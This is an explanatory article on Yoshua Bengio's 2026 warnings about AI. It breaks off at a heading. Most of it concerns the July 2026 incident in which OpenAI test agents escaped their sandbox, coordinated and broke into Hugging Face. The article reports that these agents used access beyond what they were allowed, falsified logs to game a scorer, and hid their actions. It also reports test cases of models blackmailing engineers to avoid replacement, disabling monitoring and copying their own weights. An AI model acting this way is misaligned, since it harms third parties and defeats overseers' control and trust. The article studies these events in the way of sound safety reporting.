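# Yoshua Bengio's warning that the world is "racing towards huge dangers" from AI

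## What did Bengio tell CBS News, and how did he come to that view?

Yoshua Bengio is a Canadian computer scientist and professor at the Université de Montréal whose research helped make today's artificial intelligence possible. Since 2023 he has also been one of the most prominent people warning about it. On 24 November 2026 the American broadcaster CBS News published *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*, an interview by Shaun Raviv. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, a nonprofit that supports news coverage of AI, funds Raviv's position.

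The quoted phrase doesn't specify which dangers Bengio has in mind, who is racing, or how soon he expects harm. CBS News adds in its summary of the piece that he helped bring generative AI (systems that produce text, images and other material) into the world and now worries that society isn't ready for what is coming. Raviv introduces him as someone who helped usher in a technology now entering schools, search engines, smartphones and wars.

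Bengio had warned of a race towards danger for at least two years before the interview. By autumn 2026 he could point to much more evidence of the danger. He had also become far more hopeful that a remedy exists, which makes his position more unusual than the headline suggests.

### His part in deep learning

Raviv calls Bengio the most cited scientist alive and the most cited computer scientist of all time. Citations are references in other researchers' papers, so they measure how much others have built on his work. They are good evidence that he understands how AI systems work, but weaker support for his claims about what companies and governments will do with them, which make up a good part of his warning.

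Bengio made his name with neural networks. In an interview with the Association for Computing Machinery, he recalled that he was lonely in this interest until he met people with a similar vision. The vision was that a few simple principles, like the laws of physics, might explain intelligence, and that anyone who understood them could build intelligent machines.

A neural network is a computer program that consists of many simple units in layers, in loose imitation of brain cells. Each unit takes in some numbers, multiplies each one by a "weight", adds up the results and passes on an output:

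y = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

Here the x's are the inputs, the w's are the weights, b is an adjustable constant, and f is a simple fixed function (a common one turns every negative sum into zero). The outputs of one layer become the inputs of the next. At first the weights are random, so the network's answers are useless. Training means repeatedly giving the network an example, measuring the error in its answer, and shifting every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. A "deep" network has many layers, which lets the later ones respond to more complicated patterns. In a network for pictures, early layers may pick out edges and later ones whole faces.

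Engineers choose a neural network's layout and training procedure, but the training sets its billions of weights. Nobody can reliably predict from those weights what the network will do in a new situation. This is a large part of why Bengio, a founder of the field, can say that he and his colleagues do not know how to control what they have built.

ACM gave Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, for this work, and the press has called them the "godfathers" of AI ever since. Bengio also worked on attention, a technique that lets a network give more weight to the most relevant parts of its input and that today's language models use throughout. TIME credited him in a 2023 profile with helping to develop it in 2018 for highly connected data such as social networks.

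Most of his peers went to work in industry, which offers higher salaries and far more computing power, but Bengio stayed at the university. "I want to be free in what I do," he told TIME. He founded Mila, the Quebec AI institute in Montreal, where he still has his office. He was its scientific director in June 2023, when he took part in Democracy Now!'s *Artificial Intelligence "Godfathers" Call for Regulation*. By September 2026 he was also co-chair of the United Nations' independent scientific panel on AI, according to Dakota Free Press' *Computer Scientists to Security Council* (2026).

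### The systems he is talking about

Bengio's warnings are about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A system that was at the frontier in 2023 is well behind it now. He and his interviewers mention OpenAI, Anthropic and Google more than any other companies.

Such a company trains a model in two stages, which Bengio explains for lay readers in a post of 11 September 2026, *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* The first is pretraining, in which the model learns to imitate what people have written, along with related images and videos. For text, this mostly means repeatedly predicting the next word across a large fraction of everything ever digitised. Bengio thinks the resulting store of knowledge already exceeds any individual human's.

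The second stage is reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error. The model attempts a task, the developers' procedure scores the attempt, and the weights shift so that behaviour that scored well becomes more likely and behaviour that scored badly becomes less likely. Bengio compares it to the training of animals. He describes three uses of it:

- On problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics, the model learns to write out a private "chain of thought" before it answers.
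- In agentic training it learns to complete tasks in the outside world, for instance by using software or dealing with people.
- In alignment training it earns reward for behaviour that human raters approve of, or that another AI system predicts they would approve of.

Agentic training produces AI agents, which are systems that act on their own to complete a task, such as by running software or sending messages. Somebody has to act on a chatbot's bad answer before it does harm, but an agent's mistake can do harm directly, in a company's files or on somebody else's computer.

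Researchers use the term "misalignment" when AI systems behave in ways their developers or users did not intend. It requires no malice and often looks trivial. Nolan (2025), in *AI godfather Yoshua Bengio says current AI models are showing dangerous behaviors*, reported that OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update in 2025 after users complained that it had begun to praise them excessively. OpenAI did not intend this, but people tend to rate pleasing answers highly, and training makes highly rated kinds of answers more likely.

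Bengio writes that AI systems "seek" and "try" things, but he means this as shorthand, as when people say a plant seeks sunlight. He says his argument doesn't depend on the systems having experiences.

### From ChatGPT to the pause letter

The main evidence for what Bengio believed before the end of 2022 is what he has said about it since. The fullest account is his open letter *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026), which the newsletter Transformer published on 8 October 2026. He addresses it to the researchers he trained and those who trained on his work. He writes that for a long time he played down the arguments of colleagues who thought the field was building something unsafe. He told himself that any catastrophic risks were remote and that other people would find the fixes in time. He now calls this motivated reasoning, in that he believed what he had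 to believe to keep doing work he loved.

By Bengio's account, the strain became too much after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. He realised that the field was much further along than he and many others had assumed, and that it was on a path towards powerful systems that nobody knew how to control. In January 2026 he told a Fortune reporter that his old way of thinking had "exploded in my face" when he wondered whether his children would have a future (Goldman, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yoshua Bengio says he's found a fix*).

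Bengio's account is unflattering, since he admits to ignoring good warnings for years, and that makes it more believable. But a change of mind also makes a warning more persuasive, and he may well remember the sequence of events as neater than it was. Records from 2023 fit his account of that year. He signed the nonprofit Future of Life Institute's open letter calling for a pause on large AI experiments, and by 1 June he was defending that position on Democracy Now! That year he also testified before the US Senate, began to write papers on AI policy, and told TIME that the situation "looks desperate for humanity". Three years later he used the word "desperate" again with Goldman, explaining that in 2023 he had "no notion of how we could fix the problem".

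Bengio's despair was about a technical question. In 2023 he was urging governments and companies to slow down, but he could not say what they should build instead.

Bengio's tone in 2024 was guarded. At a conference in Montreal that October, he compared AI development to driving on a winding mountain road in fog (Lowey, 2024, *AI development is like speeding in a car*). "There might be a precipice behind that fog," he said, adding that there was not enough scientific evidence to say either way. He was already using the language of the CBS headline ("We're racing ahead"), and he already saw two races, one between companies and a more dangerous one that he expected between countries. But his case then rested mainly on the argument that AI development should not move so fast when nobody knew what lay ahead.

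### LawZero and the return of hope

By June 2025, Bengio thought he had begun to see a way forward. That month he launched LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit that aims to build AI that is safe by design. In the announcement, which Nolan quotes, he cited evidence that the leading models were developing "dangerous capabilities and behaviours", such as lying, cheating, hacking and trying to preserve themselves. In a test by Anthropic, its Claude 4 model had blackmailed an engineer when facing replacement. In another experiment, a model had secretly embedded its own code in a computer system to avoid being replaced.

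Bengio called these "early warning signs", which seems about right. Researchers had set up the scenarios to see what the models would do, and no real engineer was harmed. The experiments showed that such behaviour was possible, but could not show how often it would occur in ordinary use or whether it would persist after the next round of training.

At first, Bengio sounded as worried after founding LawZero as he had before. On 1 October 2025, *AI godfather warns humanity risks extinction by hyperintelligent machines* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reported his view that companies racing for dominance could be bringing extinction closer by creating machines with their own "preservation goals". The headline put the danger within ten years.

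In his interview with Goldman on 15 January 2026, Bengio said that his optimism had risen "by a big margin" over the past year. The change came from a line of thinking at LawZero rather than a single breakthrough. That thinking had led him to what he calls Scientist AI, a system that would estimate what is true without pursuing any goals of its own. He was now "very confident" that people can build AI without hidden goals or agendas, and he thought it could happen "in a reasonable number of years".

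Bengio warned of extinction in the same year that his hope grew by a big margin, and he expressed both hope and fear in the January interview. He said he hoped the work would be ready before AI agents "get so powerful that their misalignment causes terrible problems". He also told Goldman that a technical solution would not be enough, since the wrong people could turn even a safe method into "a tool of domination".

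### The autumn of 2026

Then, in July 2026, OpenAI agents under test broke into the systems of the AI platform Hugging Face. The victim was a real company, and no researcher had staged the break-in. Bengio's public statements became more frequent and much sharper. Within five weeks he published his explanation of why agents misbehave, gave an interview to the news agency AFP, addressed the UN Security Council and wrote his letter to the staff of the AI companies.

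The most widely repeated line from Bengio's AFP interview is only partly his. AFP's headline was *'We're losing control,' Canadian AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio warns* (2026), but he was describing what companies say. He told AFP that the companies have a reason for saying that AI is moving too fast and that "we're losing control", and he clearly thinks it is a good one. In his October letter, Bengio writes in his own voice that "the recent loss of control over AI agents" is concerning. He is referring there to particular agents in particular incidents, which is a narrower claim than that humanity is losing control of the technology.

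On 23 September he told the Security Council that "the dangers are real and imminent", in a speech he published as *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*. He reused his 2024 image of a car in fog, this time with his children and grandson beside him. He did not repeat that the evidence was lacking. He said that many independent experts had validated the agents' behaviour, though he granted that the future "remains uncertain and debated". He also rejected the companies' main excuse, that they are locked in a race. "They've told us they would slow down if they could. They can," he said, telling the Council that the race is the product of the companies' own choices.

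Two of the people he was criticising spoke at the same meeting and agreed with him about the danger. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said that AI could be a risk to humanity as a whole if people manage it poorly, and Sam Altman of OpenAI said that "we could lose control of the future to AI" (Borenstein, 2026, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*). Bengio later called their speeches very similar to his own, but he does not think they are acting as if they believe what they told the Council.

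Yet in the same speech Bengio said, "I am confident we can create AI that demonstrably remains under our control." Two weeks later, in the letter urging employees to leave the frontier companies, he wrote that he had "never been more confident" that the work is heading towards AI that people can keep under control.

### More hopeful and more alarmed

These statements are compatible. Even if engineers can build a powerful AI system that stays under control, somebody could build an uncontrollable one first. Whether that happens depends on timing and on how a few companies and governments behave.

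Disaster threatens if misaligned systems become capable of catastrophic harm before a safe design is ready and the leading developers have adopted it, though this framing is not Bengio's. In 2023 he felt desperate because he could not see how a safe design would ever be ready and adopted. His work at LawZero has since persuaded him that this can happen, and fairly soon. But the risk depends on the gap between the two dates. If the date of dangerous systems moves closer faster than the date of safe ones, a person can rightly be more hopeful about the research and more frightened about the outcome. "What we and others like us lack is time," Bengio writes in October.

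Bengio made the same point conditionally at a meeting at UN headquarters in September. He said that if capabilities keep growing and nobody solves alignment, it is "almost certain" that some AIs will be smart enough to get through our defences (*Experts warn about AI safety at UN forum*, 2026). This is not a forecast that both conditions will hold, and LawZero exists to solve alignment.

It is less obvious why the events of 2026 alarmed him so much. He told AFP that "people like me have been expecting this for a long time", and in January he had told Goldman that he expected agents to improve. He seems to have been moved mostly by the response. In the October letter he complains that companies have pushed safety research down their list of priorities and that their pace towards AI that improves itself has been "relentless". He does not expect sufficient regulation in time, even though the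 companies are asking for it. S also includes adoption, because a safe design would not help much if it sat in a laboratory in Montreal while others released something more profitable.

Bengio says that for years he believed what he needed to believe because his life's work depended on it. His life's work is now LawZero, which needs money, staff and the belief that its approach will succeed, so the same thing could be happening again. This is less likely to explain his alarm, because he was calling the situation desperate in 2023, two years before he had an organisation to raise funds for. It could more easily explain his confidence, which grew along with LawZero and, by his own account, comes from his work there. He admitted to Goldman that few of the people who study catastrophic risks from AI share that confidence.

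## Which dangers does he mean?

On 23 September 2026 Bengio told the UN Security Council about three global threats: catastrophic misuse ("for example by terrorists"), concentration of power, and loss of control of AI. He gave each a line and did not explain how it would come about. He has described some of the steps in interviews.

The threats differ in who does the harm. Misuse means somebody uses AI to attack other people. Power concentrates when a few companies or governments own or command the best systems, which they may do without breaking any law. Loss of control means an AI system acts against people's wishes and they can no longer correct or stop it. A remedy for one threat can make another worse. An AI system that always obeyed its owner would prevent loss of control, but it would also be useful to a dictator.

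*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest survey of the evidence. Bengio chairs the report series, which governments started after a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England. More than 100 experts contributed to the 2026 edition, including an advisory panel nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations. The report makes no policy recommendations and does not necessarily represent Bengio's own views, which helps to explain why it is more cautious than his speeches. Its evidence ends before December 2025, and some findings are already out of date.

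When the survey came out in February, Bengio told Transformer that the pace of AI advances was "still much greater" than progress on managing the risks. The survey's own findings were less blunt. Safeguards were improving but still had significant limitations, and safety tests before release had become less reliable because models could more often detect that they were being tested. Bengio's blunter claim became the central warning of the *Preliminary Report* that the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published in July. He co-chairs that panel too, so this is not fully independent confirmation, though its members come from every UN region.

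### Misuse: cyberattacks

To do great damage through computers, an attacker needs a vulnerability (a flaw in software that lets outsiders in), code that exploits it, and a way to stay inside unnoticed. The attacker must then use that access to do the damage, for instance by shutting down a power grid.

In cyberattacks, AI is strongest at finding software flaws. In a contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, one AI system found 77% of the vulnerabilities that the organisers had planted in real software, along with some they had not. Bengio and colleagues also describe a November 2025 report from an AI company that an intruder had used the company's models to automate 80–90% of the work in an attack, with people stepping in only at critical decisions. Nobody had yet reported an attack that AI carried out alone from start to finish, and agents still lost track of what they were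 doing and failed to recover from simple errors. The Hugging Face incident made that finding out of date eight months later, although the agents responsible were being tested and were not working for criminals.

The evidence that access leads to harm is weaker. Bengio and his colleagues cite one security firm's report that ten major groups using ransomware (software that criminals use to lock or steal data and demand payment) took 92.7% more data than before. But they judge that AI's part in the increase was limited and probably secondary to other causes.

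Counting newly recorded flaws would not settle how much AI helps attackers. If the count doubled in a year and attackers kept exploiting the same small share, they would be exploiting twice as many flaws. But much of the increase in recorded flaws could come from defenders, since people usually report flaws to get them fixed. The count would also miss flaws that attackers found and kept secret.

Defenders can use the same AI abilities to find and patch flaws first, and perhaps to rewrite old software so that it has fewer of them. Bengio and colleagues leave open which side will gain more. They note that operators of critical systems find AI security tools hard to adopt because there are no standard ways to check their quality, while attackers can use any tool that works.

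Almost all of this concerns attacks on one system at a time. Encryption is different, because banks, governments and websites rely on the same few methods of scrambling data. The February survey mentioned breaking encryption as something AI could not do, because it lacked precise numerical reasoning. On 2 December, *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings from frontier AI* (Sabin, 2026) reported that the US National Security Agency wanted an immediate move to newer methods. The agency warned that adversaries are already collecting scrambled data to unlock once AI breakthroughs mature. Officials see no immediate threat, according to *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026), but researchers expect the attacks to improve. A break in a common encryption method would expose many systems at once, so it comes closer to "catastrophic" misuse than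 thousands of ordinary flaws do.

### Misuse: biological weapons

A biological attack requires much more work away from the computer. The attackers have to choose a pathogen, obtain or build it, grow enough of it, keep it stable and release it.

AI helps most with knowledge. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which OpenAI's o3, a model from 2025, outperformed 94% of specialists at troubleshooting virology procedures. This matters because people normally learn this skill only by working in a laboratory. In another study, researchers used an AI model to design a significantly modified virus from scratch, though it infects bacteria, not people.

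A high score on such a test does not show that a beginner could make a weapon. Researchers test this with "uplift studies", which compare how well people perform a task with AI and with the internet alone. For legal and safety reasons, they often use harmless substitute tasks, such as growing low-risk bacteria. Earlier studies found little or no benefit from AI, but they had few participants and tested models that soon became outdated. A later study found that models without safeguards gave substantial help.

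OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models could help a novice build a weapon. Makers of specialised biology software have done much less. In a survey of 375 AI tools for biology, only 3% had any safeguards.

The main doubt is about the physical work, because a novice still needs equipment, controlled materials and practical skill. Experts disagree about how much protection that gives. Companies that make synthetic DNA can also screen their orders, which would stop some attackers even if they had good instructions. A trained biologist has already overcome many of these obstacles, so AI may add more danger by speeding up a few malicious experts than by instructing many beginners. Bengio and colleagues treat this as an open question.

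The evidence for biological misuse is therefore weaker than for cyberattacks, but the possible harm is much greater, since a virus can spread across borders without further help from the attacker. In January 2026, Bengio said on the World Economic Forum's podcast, recorded at its meeting in Davos, that people in one country could use another country's AI to create a pandemic that harms a third country.

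### Concentration of power

If the strongest systems are dangerous in the wrong hands, somebody has to decide who may use them. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that in 2026 the US government asked Anthropic to restrict access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models because of their hacking abilities, and later asked OpenAI to limit an early version of GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners". OpenAI released the model to the public on 9 July. Both requests may have been sensible, but they meant that one government and two companies decided who got some of the world's most capable AI first.

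Bengio fears a much more lasting version of this. In his World Economic Forum interview, he described companies automating more and more work, with the enormous profits going to a few countries. Those who control the systems could also use them to develop weapons and influence public opinion. AI could then entrench a dictatorship in one country or even over the whole planet. In February, he told Transformer about two less dramatic possibilities. Companies could use AI to create or preserve monopolies, and politicians could use it to strengthen their hold on power against their opponents.

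He does not say why automation would help a dictator, but one fairly clear reason is that rulers have always depended on soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse to cooperate. A ruler whose machines did those jobs would have less to fear from a strike or a mutiny.

Some of the economic conditions for this already exist. Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars, which keeps most countries and companies out. They cite an estimate that AI could affect the tasks in around 60% of jobs in advanced economies and 40% in emerging ones. But studies up to late 2025 showed no effect on overall employment, although some found fewer jobs for people starting their careers in the most exposed occupations.

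It is much less clear that a lead in AI would last. Bengio himself said at Davos that the leading American and Chinese companies follow nearly the same technical recipe and reach similar levels within six to 12 months of each other. It is hard to dominate the world with a lead that short. But a handful of companies can hold power as a group even while they keep overtaking each other. The leader could also pull away if AI sped up AI research enough.

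One way to spread the power is to publish a model's weights so that anyone can run the model. But nobody can recall it after that, and users can remove its safeguards more easily, which makes misuse harder to prevent.

Concentration of power is the least studied of the dangers Bengio warns about. He told Transformer that issues of power get less attention than they deserve. Even the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which he chairs, has no section on concentration of power, though it has separate sections on crime, manipulation, cyberattacks, weapons, jobs and loss of control.

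#### Persuasion

There is better evidence on AI's ability to persuade. At Davos Bengio imagined organisations with bad intentions using AI to hold a personal conversation with each citizen and shift public opinion "one by one". Bengio and colleagues list several large experiments on whether AI can change people's minds:

- Among 76,977 people, conversations with AI moved opinions on policy issues by 12 percentage points.
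- Among 25,982 people, AI-written messages on policy moved opinions by 9 points, against 8 for messages that people wrote.
- Among 8,221 people, AI-written propaganda moved opinions by 21 points, against 23 for real covert propaganda.

AI was about as persuasive as people, at least in experiments with willing participants. One study suggests that AI becomes more persuasive slowly, by about 1.8 points for each tenfold increase in the computing power used for training. Findings are mixed on whether tailoring the message to the individual helps.

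There is little evidence outside the laboratory that AI propaganda is widespread or works better than human propaganda. AI produced only around 1% of the social media content that fact-checkers and others flagged as misleading. Propaganda was already cheap to write, and getting people to look at it often costs more.

That obstacle protects the public from outsiders much better than from an AI company, whose chatbot may already have hundreds of millions of users. In another experiment, 1,506 people spent five minutes writing about social media with suggestions from a biased AI system. Their views shifted by 13 points, and fewer than 30% noticed the bias. An owner who wanted to influence the public could do something similar without running a visible campaign. Bengio and colleagues cite no evidence that an AI company has done this, but the experiment suggests people might not notice if one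 did.

### Loss of control

Bengio sketched how people might lose control in his interview with AFP on 15 September, which appeared in RTL Today's *'We're losing control,' AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio tells AFP* (2026). It involves several stages:

1. AI agents become able to "get through cybersecurity barriers and enter any company".
2. They form connections with individual people and persuade them to do what suits the AI.
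3. In the longer term, AI may no longer need people in order to act in the physical world.
4. At that point, "one extreme could be the destruction of humanity".

In January he had described another step, in which an AI system copies itself onto many computers so that people can't simply turn it off.

He told AFP that the last stage is "an extreme" and that the shutdown of a banking system would already be "very, very serious". An agent that can break into well-defended companies could shut down a bank, perhaps by accident, without having to persuade anybody or survive for long afterwards. Far more would have to go wrong for AI to cause human extinction, so that claim needs much more evidence.

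Bengio and colleagues define loss of control as a situation in which people cannot regain control of AI, or can do so only at extreme cost. A break-in that people can detect and stop therefore does not qualify. Three conditions must hold for control to be lost: AI systems must be able to undermine human control, they must tend to use that ability, and people must deploy them where they have the opportunity.

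They concluded in February that current systems lacked the necessary abilities, though experiments had shown early signs of them. Models told to achieve a goal "at all costs" had disabled simulated monitoring and then given false accounts of what they had done. One model copied what it had been told were its own code and weights to a new server. But models could not reliably pass the identity checks required to rent computing power, and they broke down on long tasks.

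These limits were already receding. The length of task that agents could complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019. After July 2026 Bengio could also point to a company whose defences agents had broken through. That breach strongly supports the first stage of his account, although one case doesn't prove that agents could do the same to "any company". Progress could speed up again if AI systems begin to improve themselves. On the day that executives from three leading AI companies briefed the Security Council, Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026) described warnings that this could happen soon.

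The third stage is the most doubtful. AI runs in data centres, which depend on people for electricity, cooling and replacement chips. Until machines can run the power stations, mines and factories, an AI system that wiped out humanity would soon stop working. It could still do enormous damage before then, and it might pay, deceive or blackmail people into doing physical work for it. It might also destroy humanity without planning for its own survival. But for AI to outlive us, robotics and industry would have to advance, and we can learn little about those advances from a break-in at a software company.

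### What odds and dates has he given?

Bengio's dates are vaguer than the headlines about him. In October 2023, he wrote in *AI and Catastrophic Risk* that AI with superhuman abilities could emerge "within the next few years". The October 2025 headline about extinction "within 10 years" overstated his prediction. In the article, Quiroz-Gutierrez reported that Bengio predicted major risks from AI could start to appear in five to ten years and advised preparing in case they came sooner. Bengio discussed extinction among other catastrophes but did not put a date on it.

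By January 2026 he was less willing to predict. He told the World Economic Forum that really dangerous abilities might be years or even a decade or two away, and that he was "really agnostic". In September he told the Security Council that the dangers were "imminent". That word fits cyberattacks by AI agents, which had already begun, much better than it fits extinction.

He has not given his own probability in these remarks. In 2025 he said that even a 1% chance of extinction, or of an event that destroyed democracies, was "not acceptable". At Davos he cited a 10% figure for catastrophic outcomes, taken from a poll of researchers, and said the world should do whatever it can to reduce it to "one in a million".

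### Does a small chance justify precaution?

Bengio argues for caution because the outcome is uncertain. He says he doesn't know whether disaster is coming and that good outcomes are possible too, but that nobody has given a real argument that the good ones will prevail.

One simple way to make the argument precise is to compare the expected harm that a precaution prevents with what the precaution costs. It is worth taking if

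(p₀ − p₁) × L > C

where p₀ is the chance of disaster without the precaution, p₁ is the chance with it, L is the loss if disaster happens, and C is the cost of the precaution. With about eight billion people alive, a 1% chance of extinction amounts to 80 million expected deaths, even before counting future generations. A one-in-a-million chance amounts to 8,000. On those numbers, a precaution that cut the risk from 1% to one in a million would be worth taking at almost any plausible price.

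Nobody knows p₀. Bengio compares AI with nuclear power, where society refuses to build a plant if the probability of an accident is above a threshold. But nuclear engineers can test components and learn from decades of operation. There is no similar record for AI systems smarter than people, and no accepted way to show that a model's risk is one in a million rather than one in a thousand. A regulator who required proof of the lower figure would in effect ban the most advanced systems until the science improved. Bengio might accept that, but it goes much further than "be cautious" suggests.

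A large enough L can also make almost any story seem urgent. If a one-in-a-billion chance of extinction were enough, people would have to take precautions against countless far-fetched threats, some of which would call for opposite measures. The argument therefore needs a reason to think the risk is more than negligible. Bengio can point to the experiments and to what agents did in 2026, which show that agents can deceive people and break into computers. That makes it hard to call the risk zero, but this evidence isn't enough to determine whether the chance of extinction is 10% or 0.01%.

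Precautions can also do harm. Bengio wants more AI research in medicine and on climate change, and delaying useful work in these areas could lead to more deaths. Bengio and colleagues call a version of this problem the "evidence dilemma". Governments that act too early may commit themselves to measures that don't work, but waiting for firm evidence may leave people unprotected. A precaution against one danger can also increase another. For example, strict limits on who may build frontier AI could reduce misuse but give more power to the few companies that get permission.

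These objections weaken the case for some precautions much more than for others. Reporting security incidents and letting independent experts test new models are small burdens compared with the possible harm, so even a low estimate of the risk would justify them. Justifying a complete halt to development would take either a higher estimate or good reason to think the delay would reduce the risk. The permanence of extinction is a strong point in favour of Bengio's argument here. Society could still get most of the benefits of AI if they arrived five years late, although people who died in the meantime would miss them.

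The argument is also weaker for some of the catastrophes he names. He puts the end of democracy alongside the end of humanity, but people have recovered from dictatorship many times. Unless AI made a dictatorship permanent, L would be far smaller, and a 1% chance would not justify the same sacrifices.

He also has an argument that does not depend on the size of p₀. A small group in a few countries is making decisions that put everyone else at risk, and he told the Council that "decisions that affect us all should be made by us all". People may reasonably object to others gambling with their lives, even if the odds are good. This is a reason to give the public a say over frontier AI, though the public might well accept more risk than Bengio would.

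## What did AI agents do in the incidents he points to?

Bengio told the Security Council in September that the agents' behaviour was "well documented and validated by many independent experts". The best-documented case is the July break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the fullest account of what the agents did. METR, a nonprofit that measures the abilities and risks of AI systems, published it on 26 August, and OpenAI published its own technical report the same day. There is less evidence on the other 2026 incidents, and some of it comes only from the company whose agents misbehaved.

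### The test at OpenAI

OpenAI was measuring how good two of its models were at hacking. In its test, ExploitGym, an AI agent gets a program with a known flaw and must turn that flaw into a working attack. The agent proves it has succeeded by retrieving a "flag", a piece of data hidden in the system under attack. The instructions allowed agents to use only the specified flaw. OpenAI ran them in a sandbox, a closed environment that was supposed to keep them off the internet and apart from each other. It also switched off the filters that stop its public models from helping with hacking, so that it could measure the tested models' full ability.

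About 5% of the agents that later joined the attack ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model. Nearly all the others ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release. OpenAI had trained the internal model to be persistent and to work well with other agents.

The test's creators estimate that 30–40% of the tasks had no solution because the specified flaw can't lead to a working attack. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%) across many attempts. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents went on to discuss with each other.

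OpenAI had already had several warnings. In May, agents in training had begun leaving each other notes on a shared internal service that OpenAI had provided for downloading software. On 27 June a security alert led staff to find agents in an earlier run of ExploitGym using the same service as a message board. The staff on call advised that the run could continue. A week later the agents' heavy traffic crashed the service, and OpenAI discovered that they had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI replaced the service, fixed the flaws it knew about and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July. It admits that the leaders responsible for handling incidents did not yet see the significance of the agents' messages to each other.

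### From a request for help to a break-in

Late on 8 July, an agent with an impossible task asked for ideas on a new message board. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted more than a thousand messages. By the end of 13 July, roughly 1,200 agents had sent each other over 70,000 messages and files. OpenAI had launched at least tens of thousands of agents, so most never joined in.

The agents soon found a way to produce the flag for any task without using the specified flaw. They could have submitted it and received full marks. But they had read the ExploitGym paper, which led them to expect that an automated scorer would check the record of their actions and fail any agent that had cheated. Hundreds of agents then spent days looking for ways to defeat this check, which OpenAI had not set up.

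The agents divided up the work, and one of them handed out hundreds of assignments. Some ran risky experiments that could ruin their own chances but might help the others, and recruiters pressured those that hesitated. The agents also made rules about who could veto a dangerous step, though they didn't always apply them sensibly. One agent allowed about 40 seconds for objections and went ahead when none came.

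The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this project. Agents were searching for records of earlier runs of the test, or anything else that might show how the scorer worked. Between 8 and 11 July, they escaped the sandbox, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's internal systems by exploiting software flaws and exposed login credentials.

Once a few agents had shown that this was possible, the others joined quickly. More than 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the board for some hours took part, and the total reached about 700. In under 13 hours they went from running commands on one part of Hugging Face's systems to having administrative access across several groups of machines. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including all the main coordinators, stopped at the same time. Wijk and colleagues think something outside the agents shut them down, but could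 not find out what. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July.

### Who noticed, and what damage the agents did

Hugging Face discovered the intrusion before OpenAI knew that its agents were involved. On 16 July, Hugging Face announced in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous AI agent system had carried out the entire attack. It had reported the break-in to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

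OpenAI got in touch the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July, an alert showed unusual activity inside OpenAI's research systems, where agents had by then gained administrator access. While investigating, staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on another company's service. Hugging Face recognised some of the credentials from its own investigation, and OpenAI publicly took responsibility on 21 July. OpenAI had taken a week after the attack ended to realise that its agents were behind it.

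The agents ran commands on 41 of the server processes that handle Hugging Face's datasets. They also downloaded four private collections of code and some private data. Hugging Face found no evidence that they had tampered with its public models and datasets. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, adds that the agents had obtained permission to change some of Hugging Face's code, but that the company found no unauthorised change in any software it released. The agents also broke into a program run by a customer of the cloud company Modal, and used somebody's account on a service that OpenAI has not named. OpenAI reports no effect on its own customers' data.

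The agents did much less damage than they could have with that level of access. When one agent found that it could restart or delete Hugging Face's machines, it held back, citing "huge ethical risks" in its reasoning, but it kept using stolen credentials. The agents also had little reason to damage the company, because they wanted information about a test.

### What the outside investigators could establish

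Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, another AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. OpenAI gave them the contents of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts, which record each agent's actions and its private chain of thought. They also questioned nine OpenAI researchers. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI could remove confidential material from their report, but they write that it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it.

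The transcripts show that agents often recognised that they were breaking the rules. "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra," one wrote, referring to Hugging Face's systems. Another conceded that the attack was outside the scope of its task and then reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." But one agent refused to take part because the activity was malicious, and another vetoed a plan to email a real researcher under false pretences. A search of all the transcripts found only three to six agents that had considered alerting a human, and none did.

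Wijk and colleagues also had an AI system sort the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack during the busiest hour. It found that 97 were interested in the scorer and 21 wanted to help other agents or the group. Many had no clear idea how the attack would help them and seem to have joined hoping that something useful would turn up.

In about 7% of the transcripts, agents falsified entries to misrepresent their own actions. All the examples the team found were small trials. The agents' reasoning was nearly always about fooling the automated scorer and very rarely about fooling people, which is evidence against the idea that they were plotting against their developers. But a person who relied on the same falsified record would also be misled.

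The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so Wijk and colleagues gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. These agents made mistakes and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. One analysis did not make clear that an agent had been plainly malicious and deceptive. Wijk and colleagues saw no sign that GPT-5.6 Sol had lied to them, but they could not rule it out. The finding that agents rarely thought about deceiving people is therefore less certain than the evidence that they broke in, which Hugging Face's own records support.

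The investigators couldn't run the main research model themselves because OpenAI had blocked access to it. Their work covered only the period up to 13 July, so it left out the later attack on OpenAI's own systems.

### Where OpenAI's account differs

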